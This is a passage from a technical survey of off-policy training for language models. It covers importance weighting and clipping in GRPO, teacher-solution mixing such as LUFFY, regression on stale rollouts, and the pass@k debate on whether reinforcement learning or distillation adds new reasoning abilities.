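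Pan and colleagues, who started from the same Tülu checkpoint, attribute more importance to the quality of the chosen responses. Better chosen responses with a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval, while a wider gap with the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4. The two papers may disagree partly because they used different tests. The same improvement in chosen responses added only 0.7 to 2.8 points on a set of school maths problems, and Geng and colleagues averaged over 11 tests, only one of which was AlpacaEval. But the tests can't fully explain the disagreement, because training on Geng and colleagues' weak Qwen pairs gave a score of 36.1 on AlpacaEval, compared with 32.8 for training on Tülu 3's much better responses.

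Training on preference pairs can harm a model even when both responses are good. When Geng and colleagues paired responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen with responses from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version, the trained model ended up worse than it started. Training had made both the chosen and the rejected responses less likely. Both were much better than what the model could write, so Geng and colleagues suspect that it was learning to avoid good behaviour. SFT on the chosen responses would have raised their probability.

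## Reusing reward-labelled trajectories from another policy

A reward-labelled trajectory is a single response with a reward, and a trainer could use it for reinforcement learning even if another policy generated it. However, the policy gradient is an average over the current model's own responses. Importance weights correct exactly for the difference between the two policies, but they become so noisy on long text that practical methods allow some error instead.

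### Importance weights

Let $\mu$ be the behaviour policy that wrote the responses, and let $g(y)=(R(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be what one response contributes to the policy gradient. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu$ turns an average over the model's responses into an average over the stored ones:

$$\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,g(y)=\sum_y\mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,g(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w(y)\,g(y)\big]$$

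The ratio $w(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$ is the importance weight. Suppose an old checkpoint solved an equation by factoring 80% of the time and by the quadratic formula 20%, while the current model uses each method half the time. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for factoring and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the formula. In 100 stored solutions, the 80 that use factoring then count as 50, and the 20 that use the formula also count as 50.

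The weighted estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, if the behaviour policy gives some probability to every response the current model might write and the trainer knows each response's exact probability under both policies. If the old checkpoint never used the quadratic formula, reweighting its responses cannot supply the missing solutions. Sampling only from the most likely tokens can break the first condition without anyone noticing.

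### Why exact weights fail on long text

The weight of a response is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the current model makes every token 1.1 times as probable as the behaviour policy does, a 100-token response has a weight of about 13,800. If every ratio is 0.9, the weight is about 0.00003.

In practice, high and low ratios partly cancel, but the weights still spread out as responses get longer. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two tokens with equal probability at each step, and the current model chooses them 55% and 45% of the time. The ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, which average to 1. After 1,000 steps, a typical weight is about 0.007, but the average is still 1 because a few rare responses have very large weights. The average squared weight is about 21,000, so it takes roughly that many stored responses to give as precise an estimate as one fresh response.

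Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure the problem with the effective sample size:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Four responses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If one weight is 10 and the other three are 0.1, the effective sample size is 1.06, and the response with the large weight almost entirely determines the update. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with responses up to 10 updates old. They capped the weights at 8, but the effective sample size still collapsed. The gap between the current model and the model that generated the responses then rose sharply, and accuracy dropped steeply.

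One remedy is to take smaller steps when the data is less informative, multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the effective sample size relative to on-policy training, and to choose the baseline that minimises the noise. With both changes and a lag of 10 updates, the model scored 71.6% on MATH-500, compared with 72.0% for synchronous training, and took 93 GPU hours instead of 134. In a task with tool calls and a lag of 2, it scored 27.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 26.7%, and took 169 hours instead of 420, partly because the run was shorter, with 220 updates instead of 300.

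### Per-token weights, truncation and clipping

Most systems avoid the long product by giving each token only its own ratio, $\rho_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})/\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$. This greatly reduces the noise, but it ignores how likely the current model is to reach the prefix. If a prefix has become 1,000 times less likely and every ratio after it is 1, the next token gets full weight, although its exact weight would be about 0.001. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) restores some information about the prefix to the weights. With very stale data, its method scored 1.4 points higher than M2PO, which discards tokens with extreme ratios.

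Truncation caps the weights of responses whose probability has risen most under the current model, which biases the estimate towards the old policy. Masking discards responses or tokens with extreme ratios entirely, so the model learns nothing from them.

PPO uses clipping, and GRPO takes over the same formula:

$$\min\big(r_tA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the older policy. The advantage $A$ is how far the response's reward is above or below what was expected. GRPO computes it by subtracting the average reward of several attempts at the same problem, and usually dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards. The clip function limits $r_t$ to a range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. The table shows the weight on a token's gradient after clipping.

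| Response | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than average | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Worse than average | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The formula stops pushing a good token up once it has become 1.2 times as likely, and stops pushing a bad one down once it has become 0.8 times as likely. A bad token that has become more likely still gets a strong push downwards, so *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) simplifies when it describes the gradient as zero everywhere outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2.

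Clipping introduces bias because it drops tokens according to how far their probabilities have already moved. It also can't bring a model back after a large step. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) points out that every ratio is 1 before the first update on a fresh batch, so clipping doesn't limit that update. *Stale but Stable* (2026) argues that a single clipping range works badly when data varies in staleness, because a narrow range slows learning from fresh tokens and a wide one allows too much change on the stalest. Its method uses a narrower range for staler data.

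### Which program's probabilities go into the ratio

Sampling and training software compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights, and these differences can add up over a long response. With a 0.1% difference on each token of a 10,000-token response, the probability of the whole response typically differs by about 10% if the differences go in random directions, because they mostly cancel. If they all go in the same direction, it differs by a factor of about 22,000.

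Ritter and colleagues cite a 2025 investigation which found that sudden increases in this mismatch contributed to the collapse of GRPO runs. Developers can make the two programs agree more closely, but this may slow generation and doesn't help with stale weights. Huang and colleagues tried a more precise number format in runs with a lag of 12 updates, and it delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Developers can also multiply the GRPO loss by a second ratio, which compares the training program's probabilities with those the sampler recorded.

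This correction is easy to leave out by accident. Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with software that recomputed the "old" probabilities from the model being trained. Each batch was used for one update, so both probabilities in each ratio came from the same weights. Every ratio was therefore exactly 1, and clipping had no effect, however stale the responses were.

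When the sampler received new model weights every 64 updates, the three runs still ended at 74% to 78% accuracy. When it received them every 96 updates, they ended at 11%, 28% and 10%. Importance weights computed from the sampler's recorded probabilities and capped at 2 kept accuracy at 76% to 79%. The model is small and each run lasted only 100 updates, but the experiment isolates the effect of the correction well. It also shows that accuracy can hold steady as the data becomes more stale, then drop abruptly past a certain point.

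In a different training program, Pan initially found that runs with capped importance weights fell to zero reward, but the program had trained on its first batch for 33 updates. When each update used a new batch, the method reached 67% to 68% accuracy. Some published failures of importance weighting could have similar causes.

### Adding a teacher's solutions to reinforcement learning

Teacher text is much further from the student's distribution than a slightly old rollout. The teacher's probabilities are often unknown, and even when they are available, the two models may tokenize text differently. Suppose the probabilities are known, and the teacher gives each token of a 100-token solution a probability of 90% while the student gives it 30%. The importance weight is then about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸. This weight is correct, since the student would almost never write the solution on-policy and so would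 learn almost nothing from it. But the trainer added the solution because the student wouldn't write it, so the weight defeats the purpose of including it.

A trainer who wants the student to learn from such text therefore has to give it more than its exact weight. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, do this with a method called LUFFY:

1. For each maths problem, take one correct solution by DeepSeek-R1 and seven fresh attempts by the student.
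2. Give each response a reward of 1 or 0 and subtract the average of all eight. If the student fails every time, the teacher's solution gets an advantage of +0.875 and each attempt gets −0.125. If all seven attempts succeed, every advantage is zero.
3. Train on the student's attempts with the usual GRPO ratio and clipping.
4. For the teacher's solution, treat the teacher's probability for every token as 1, so the ratio is simply the student's probability $p$. Leave out clipping.
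5. Replace that ratio with $f(p)=p/(p+0.1)$, which Yan and colleagues call policy shaping.

A probability of 1 for every token would be correct only if the teacher always wrote the same solution. Without the fifth step, the loss on the teacher's solution is the DFT loss multiplied by the advantage, so it has little effect on tokens to which the student assigns low probability. The table compares how strongly each method raises the score of a teacher's token, before multiplication by the advantage.

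| Student's probability | Ordinary SFT | LUFFY without shaping | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.225 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.069 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.009 |

LUFFY makes its largest updates to tokens with a probability of about 8%. In the experiments, the version without shaping improved quickly and then levelled off at about the same accuracy as on-policy reinforcement learning, while the version with shaping kept improving.

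Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 45,000 problems. LUFFY beat both on-policy training and SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and took 59% of the latter's GPU hours. With Llama-3.1-8B on hard problems, on-policy training failed because the model almost never earned a reward, while LUFFY's rewards kept rising.

A year later, in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found that bugs had weakened the SFT runs used for comparison. Training software often splits a batch into parts to save memory and adds up their gradients, but in one widely used library only the first part's gradient reached the optimiser. A smaller bug gave batches of short and long responses the wrong relative weights. Fixing both raised SFT's average over six tests from 48.3 to 54.0. LUFFY ran on other software, so the main bug affected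 only the methods it was compared with.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six maths tests | Three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy reinforcement learning (Yan and colleagues) | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning (Yan and colleagues) | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY (Yan and colleagues) | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY (rerun by Limozin and colleagues) | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| Corrected SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 |
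| Corrected SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 59.9 |

Corrected SFT beat LUFFY in mathematics even without reinforcement learning. Adding 50 steps of reinforcement learning brought its score to 55.6, with a little over half of LUFFY's computation. The difference was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 43.7 on five maths tests after corrected SFT and reinforcement learning, compared with 14.4 with LUFFY.

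The rerun of LUFFY used a single random seed, and Limozin and colleagues did not test whether mixing in teacher solutions helps a model after proper SFT. But the results remove the main evidence for mixing teacher solutions into reinforcement learning instead of training on them first. They also suggest that training on the solutions first helps because the model then begins reinforcement learning with frequent rewards, whereas LUFFY has to teach the student to solve problems while also refining its attempts.

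The trainer can also put the outside text in the prefix. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) conditions the model on prefixes that are far off-policy, which can help it solve hard problems. If the trainer leaves the given prefix out of the loss, the remaining tokens need no importance weights, because the model samples them itself.

### Why wrong answers are harder to reuse

LUFFY's dataset contains only correct teacher solutions. A model learns much less from a wrong solution than from a correct one, because a wrong solution rules out only one of countless possible responses, perhaps one the model would never have written.

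Training on wrong answers can also damage the model. SFT raises a token's logit with a gradient of size $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so the gradient shrinks to zero as the token becomes certain. Lowering the log-probability of a wrong answer reverses the gradient's direction but not its size, so it grows as the token becomes less likely. On-policy training corrects this because the model stops generating the wrong answer, but a stored answer stays in the dataset and training keeps lowering its probability.

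Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital with "Sydney" 90% of the time, "Melbourne" 9% and "Perth" 1%, and the stored response is "Perth". One step of size 1 against "Perth" lowers its probability to 0.2% and raises that of "Sydney" to 95.6%. The model becomes more confident in another wrong answer because most of the lost probability goes to tokens that were already likely. Effects like this may help explain why *BAPO* (2025) found that GRPO runs on staler data lost variety faster and became less stable.

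Importance weights reduce the danger, because a token's ratio falls along with its probability. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) found that this doesn't protect the rest of the response. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 1,024 updates on each batch of rollouts. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, clipping excluded more and more tokens and accuracy levelled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

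Before the collapse, some tokens in below-average responses had become extremely unlikely, with ratios below 1 in 10,000. Removing only those tokens from training did not prevent the collapse, but removing the other tokens that came after them did. These later tokens often had ordinary ratios. Because per-token weights ignore the prefix, the trainer kept pushing these tokens down at nearly full strength, even though the current model would hardly ever reach the prefixes before them.

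Huang and colleagues' method, μ-GRPO, keeps the wide clipping range and discards a below-average response if any of its tokens falls below the threshold. They note that DeepSeek-V3.2 has a similar rule for responses that are both worse than average and too far off-policy. The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests with 4 or 1,024 updates per batch.

| Model | GRPO, 4 updates | GRPO, 1,024 updates | μ-GRPO, 1,024 updates |
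|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 |

μ-GRPO took about two-thirds as long as standard GRPO on average. All the scores come from whichever checkpoint did best on the tests themselves, which hides any decline later in training. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy fell to 45.7 when one batch served all 4,096 updates, so some new data was still useful.

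### Regression on old rollouts

Ritter and colleagues do without importance weights. Their method, OAPL, starts from the same goal as DPO, a high reward with a KL penalty, but the penalty is for moving away from the lagged model that wrote the responses, $\mu$. The optimal policy satisfies $\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-V^*(x)$, so OAPL trains the model to make the two sides equal:

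$$\min_\theta\sum_x\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\mu(y_i\mid x)}-\big(r(x,y_i)-\hat V(x)\big)\right)^2,\qquad \hat V(x)=\beta\ln\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}$$

$G$ is the number of responses to a problem. The equation holds for every response at the optimum, so training doesn't need to reweight the stored responses to match the current model's distribution. As with DPO, the loss doesn't directly constrain responses outside the data.

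If two of eight responses are correct and $\beta$ is 1, then $\hat V$ is 0.36. The targets are +0.64 for a correct response and −0.36 for a wrong one. At the start, the update is an ordinary policy gradient step with $\hat V$ as the baseline. The update weakens as a response approaches its target and reverses beyond it, so the loss doesn't keep lowering a wrong answer's probability indefinitely.

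In practice, Ritter and colleagues used $\beta = 1$ to compute $\hat V$ but $\beta = 0.001$ in front of the log-ratio, so the derivation no longer holds exactly. A wrong response in the example then reaches its target when its log-probability has fallen by 357. Spread evenly over 10,000 tokens, this lowers each token's probability by about 3.5%.

The OAPL runs on mathematics trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gave the sampler new weights every 50 updates. The GRPO runs used importance weights and data at most one update old. OAPL had higher average accuracy over three runs on all three sets of competition problems, and it also trained stably with an interval of 100. This is a striking result with much older data, but the comparison changed the loss as well as the age of the data. The paper also reports a search for good values of $\beta$ but mentions no similar search for GRPO.

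For programming, they sampled eight answers to each problem from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, dropped problems with no correct answer, and trained for about 400 updates without refreshing the sampler. They then sampled once more, on 4,000 problems, and trained again. The resulting model matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder, a published model trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO. It used about 200,000 sampled answers, while DeepCoder used 650,000. The two runs were not matched, so some of the difference may come from the choice of problems or other settings. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn a great deal from two rounds of sampling.

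### How much staleness a run can tolerate

Developers accept stale data to reduce the time machines spend waiting. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* explains that a tight limit on lag forces either the sampling machines or the training machines to wait for the other. When Tian and colleagues ran GRPO asynchronously with a maximum lag of 4, the trainer was idle 24.2% of the time. With μ-GRPO and a maximum lag of 1,024, it was idle 0.6% of the time, and accuracy was almost the same (47.7% against 47.9%).

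Other groups report worse results at much smaller lags. In *GAC* (2026), GRPO collapsed at a lag of 32. At a lag of 16, M2PO and the method from *BAPO* scored 4 to 5 points below synchronous training on Qwen3-8B. The paper's own method, which controls how closely successive gradients align, came within 0.1 points of synchronous training. Yet when Tian and colleagues ran M2PO on Qwen3-8B-Base with 1,024 updates per batch, it finished only 0.2 points below standard GRPO, so the harm from stale data must depend on more than the number of updates.

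The learning rate probably explains part of the disagreement. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* found that it determined both which intervals between weight refreshes were stable and how long an unstable run lasted. Two Llama models collapsed after 32 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and after 320 at 10⁻⁷. Among the runs that collapsed, the interval did not affect when they did so. A lower learning rate can therefore postpone a collapse without preventing it, and some unstable runs improved at first. With an interval of 32, the 3-billion-parameter model collapsed at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ but was still stable after about 1,400 updates at 8 × 10⁻⁸.

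## Whether outside trajectories teach abilities the model lacked

On-policy reinforcement learning can only reward what the model writes, while a teacher or a person can write things the model never would. Many researchers have therefore concluded that outside text teaches new abilities, and the evidence for this is fairly good. They have also concluded that reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more dependable, but results from 2025 and 2026 contradict this in some settings.

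### Reachable behaviour and frequent behaviour

Strictly speaking, no training gives a language model a response it couldn't have written before, because the model assigns every token a probability above zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore define effective support with a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal{E}_\epsilon=\{(s,a):d(s,a)\ge\epsilon\}$$

Here $d(s,a)$ is the share of the model's token choices, over a given set of prompts, in which it reaches the prefix $s$ and then writes the token $a$. Training expands the support when it raises a choice's share above the threshold, and it reshapes behaviour when it moves probability among choices already above it. With a threshold of one in 10,000, going from one in a million to one in a hundred is expansion, and going from 20% to 80% is reshaping. But going from one in 11,000 to one in 9,000 also counts as expansion, so we can't judge how much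 a model has learned from the label alone.

Nobody can measure this for every prefix. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) applies the threshold to whole questions instead. It counts a question as accessible if the model's chance of answering it correctly exceeds $\epsilon$. The number of attempts limits what an experiment can detect. If a model solves a question once in 10,000 attempts, an experiment with 1,024 attempts has only about a 10% chance of producing a success.

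### A solution with a probability of one in a million

Suppose all the correct solutions to a problem have a combined probability of one in a million. If a trainer samples 64 attempts per visit to the problem, only about one visit in 15,600 will produce a correct solution. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that when all the attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the reward. A single demonstration would put a correct solution into the first batch.

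This argument assumes that the model must find the whole solution at once, that its chance of success stays the same during training, and that it starts from the bare question. Any of these assumptions can be false. Suppose the solution takes six decisions and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, so its success rate is one in a million. On an easier problem that needs only two of those decisions, its success rate is 1%, and it has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy on every decision to 50%, its success rate on the original problem rises to one in 64, and it has a 63% chance of solving that problem at least once in 64 attempts, without having seen a demonstration.

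Hints shorten the search too. If the prompt reveals the first three decisions, the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the other three right, and training produces a success about once in 16 visits.

The demonstration also contributes less than the argument requires. It supplies one correct solution, but the model still has to learn to make all six decisions without help, and to make similar ones on the next problem.

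### DeepSeek's comparison

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, one trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and the other trained to imitate R1's outputs.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Imitating R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

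Imitation scored higher on every test, by 13 points on average. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports a smaller lead in a similar comparison by Mistral, which used a 24-billion-parameter model. The distilled version averaged 60.7, against 58.9 for reinforcement learning alone.

The experiment shows that copying a strong model takes less compute than repeating its training on a small one. It doesn't show that imitation could have produced R1, which acquired much of its skill through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek wrote that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. We also can't tell from average accuracy whether the student can now solve problems it couldn't solve before, or just solves the same problems more often.

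### Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds

To separate these possibilities, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. They usually sample $n$ attempts, count the correct ones, $c$, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@k for a large $k$ gives a rough idea of which problems the model can solve at all.

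Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the main dispute in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B on held-out problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions.

| Steps of GRPO | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
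| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled reliability but reduced the share of problems solved at least once. After reinforcement learning, a related model solved 19 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, all among the 23 that the base model solved. Results on programming and visual problems showed the same trend. However, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored well above its base model at every number of attempts.

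Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning stays within the base model's abilities and that distillation can extend them. Their claim about reinforcement learning is a little stronger than their results support. When they compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on Omni-MATH, models trained with three of them matched or slightly outperformed the base model at 256 attempts per problem. The clear losses relative to the base model came with longer training.

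### Lucky guesses and very large samples

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) raises this objection and counts an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. By this measure, reinforcement learning improved results at every number of attempts.

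To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues had already removed the AIME questions that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, and read the solutions to the hardest of those left. The base model had at least one valid solution to five of six problems, and the trained model to four. Six problems is a small sample, but the base model also caught up with the trained model on programming problems, where guessing almost never passes the unit tests. Guessing therefore inflates the base model's mathematics scores but doesn't explain the whole pattern.

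Wu and colleagues took far more samples, up to 16,384 per question on some tasks. Their tests included ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Nvidia trained with unusually long reinforcement learning to extend its abilities. Across 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its starting model never solved, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both it and the starting model reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On a few other puzzles, ProRL still outperformed its starting model at the largest number of samples tested.

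Chance accounts for some of this turnover. If two identical models each solve a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, and each gets 8,192 attempts, the question will appear lost 23% of the time and gained 23% of the time. But chance alone would produce roughly equal gains and losses, and there were 48 gains and 175 losses. The AIME results are weaker evidence. ProRL solved 83.3% of the 2024 problems within 8,192 attempts and its starting model solved 93.3%, but random guessing would solve nearly all of them in that many attempts.

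### How few choices have to change

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) traced reinforcement learning's gains to individual tokens. Training had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write each solution, but inserted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%. Just forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2%.

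The borrowed tokens changed everything after them and made the solutions almost twice as long as the base model's, even though the base model could write nearly all of the text itself. So what looks like pure reshaping, a small change in the probabilities at a few prefixes, can produce whole solutions that almost never appeared before. The mixed system also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so at least some of the narrowing isn't necessary for the higher accuracy.

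### New procedures from familiar steps

The strongest evidence against a fixed limit comes from artificial tasks, where the experimenters know exactly what the model has seen. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time. They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed valid shortcuts.

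The starting model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. Early in training it got better at single steps, and later it began to merge them. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", it learned to turn "bae" directly into "a". Most of the training problems were easy enough to solve without shortcuts, so the model received rewards from the beginning, much as in the six-decision example. On a task of simplifying logic circuits, Qwen3-4B likewise learned compressed solutions that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts.

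Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy to imitate its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first and then levelled off. Imitation trained the copy on every step of a successful solution, including harmless invalid ones, whereas GRPO also used failed attempts, in which invalid steps were more common. Both copies trained on their own text, so the difference came from how the loss used that text.

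Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found something similar with functions that transform strings. Once a model knew the individual functions, reinforcement learning taught it to apply one to the output of another, including in combinations it hadn't practised and in longer chains. Next-token training with the same data didn't teach it to do this. But the practice problems had to contain combinations. Yuan and colleagues report in their blog post that reinforcement learning on single functions improved only those functions. Likewise, in *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. In *Composition-RL* (2026), adding two-part problems to the training of a 4-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy on three-part problems from 40.3% to 69.4%.

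Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, disagree with Yuan and colleagues about where the ability to combine skills comes from. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on simple combinations was enough to teach it. In *Select and Improve*, reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts worked only if the earlier demonstrations had included two-part problems. This may be because the reinforcement learning started with three-part problems, on which a model that has never combined skills may almost never earn a reward. If so, a developer could supply the missing step with either demonstrations or easier practice problems.

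### What demonstrations add

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also show how demonstrations can determine what later reinforcement learning achieves. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic problems with relabelled numbers. Some required the model to apply a series of operations to a known number, and others to work out the starting number from the result. The demonstrations worked forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both. The table shows accuracy on longer problems before and after reinforcement learning.

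| Strategy in the demonstrations | Finding the result | Finding the starting number |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 97.1 → 99.3 | 10.7 → 11.0 |
| Backwards only | 11.9 → 11.6 | 38.9 → 96.0 |
| Both | 64.3 → 97.1 | 27.1 → 94.1 |

Reinforcement learning quickly taught the third model which strategy to use for each problem, but the first two models never discovered the strategy they lacked. Here, the outside text provided a strategy that the models' own practice did not.

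Wu and colleagues compared SFT and reinforcement learning using the same starting model and dataset, which few studies have done. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 103,000 maths problems, once with each method. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, the reinforcement learning model solved 40.8% on the first attempt and the SFT model 36.0%. Within 256 attempts, the SFT model solved 66.9% and the reinforcement learning model 55.2%, compared with 63.2% for the starting model. The SFT model solved at least as many problems as the starting model on all six tests, while the reinforcement learning model solved fewer on four.

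A few demonstrations may be enough to teach a model new abilities if the developer chooses them well. Cai and colleagues gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find problems at the edge of its ability. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these problems and then ran reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by an average of 0.5. Of 538 test problems that the starting models had never solved, 226 became solvable.

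Cai and colleagues also chose the reinforcement learning problems by difficulty, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher's solutions. One of their starting models, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, scored 0% on AIME 2024 in a single attempt, although DeepSeek reports 86% for it. Something in the test setup must have lowered its score, so some of its "unsolved" problems were probably within its ability.

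Demonstrations can also narrow the range of questions a model can answer. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent on 200 questions, half of which needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. They tested it on 100 new questions of this sequential kind, with 64 attempts at each. The starting model solved 77, the model after SFT solved 73, and the model after reinforcement learning solved 81.

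After reinforcement learning, the model could solve five questions that the starting model could not, and it could no longer solve one. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven 22% of the time. The comparison with SFT is more convincing, since nine questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after SFT. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration, because both models trained on the same questions. But they built the SFT demonstrations from the dataset's annotations, and demonstrations from an agent's real searches might have taught the model more.

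### Small students and long reasoning

A model can also be too small to benefit from the demonstrations it receives. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), by Yuetai Li and colleagues, found that students of up to 3 billion parameters didn't consistently benefit from long worked reasoning or from the largest teachers. They often learned more from shorter solutions or weaker teachers, and a mixture of long and short solutions worked better than either alone. A weak student may pick up the length of a teacher's reasoning without its accuracy, as in on-policy distillation.

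Small models can evidently learn long reasoning from enough examples. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using about 800,000 samples according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Wu and colleagues found that this student, which was ProRL's starting point, averaged 54.5% on maths tests. How much a student learns also depends on how well it matches its teacher, for example in how far their likely next tokens overlap.

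### Facts the model doesn't know

Demonstrations containing unfamiliar facts can teach a model to give wrong answers. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned one of Google's PaLM 2 models on factual questions and varied how many of the answers it already knew. The model learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones. As it learned the unfamiliar ones, it began to get questions wrong about other facts it had known before. Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm, because by then the model had learned few of the unfamiliar facts.

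Suppose the training data gives the birthplace of an obscure painter the model has never come across. The model can't derive the answer from what it knows, so it can either memorise it or learn to name a plausible town whenever someone asks about a birthplace. The habit of guessing carries over to questions about other painters. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Katie Kang and colleagues found that models answer unfamiliar questions much as the unfamiliar training examples did. If those examples say "I don't know", the model tends to say so too. To decide which examples should say that, the developer has to know what the student knows, and the human expert or larger teacher writing the answers usually doesn't.

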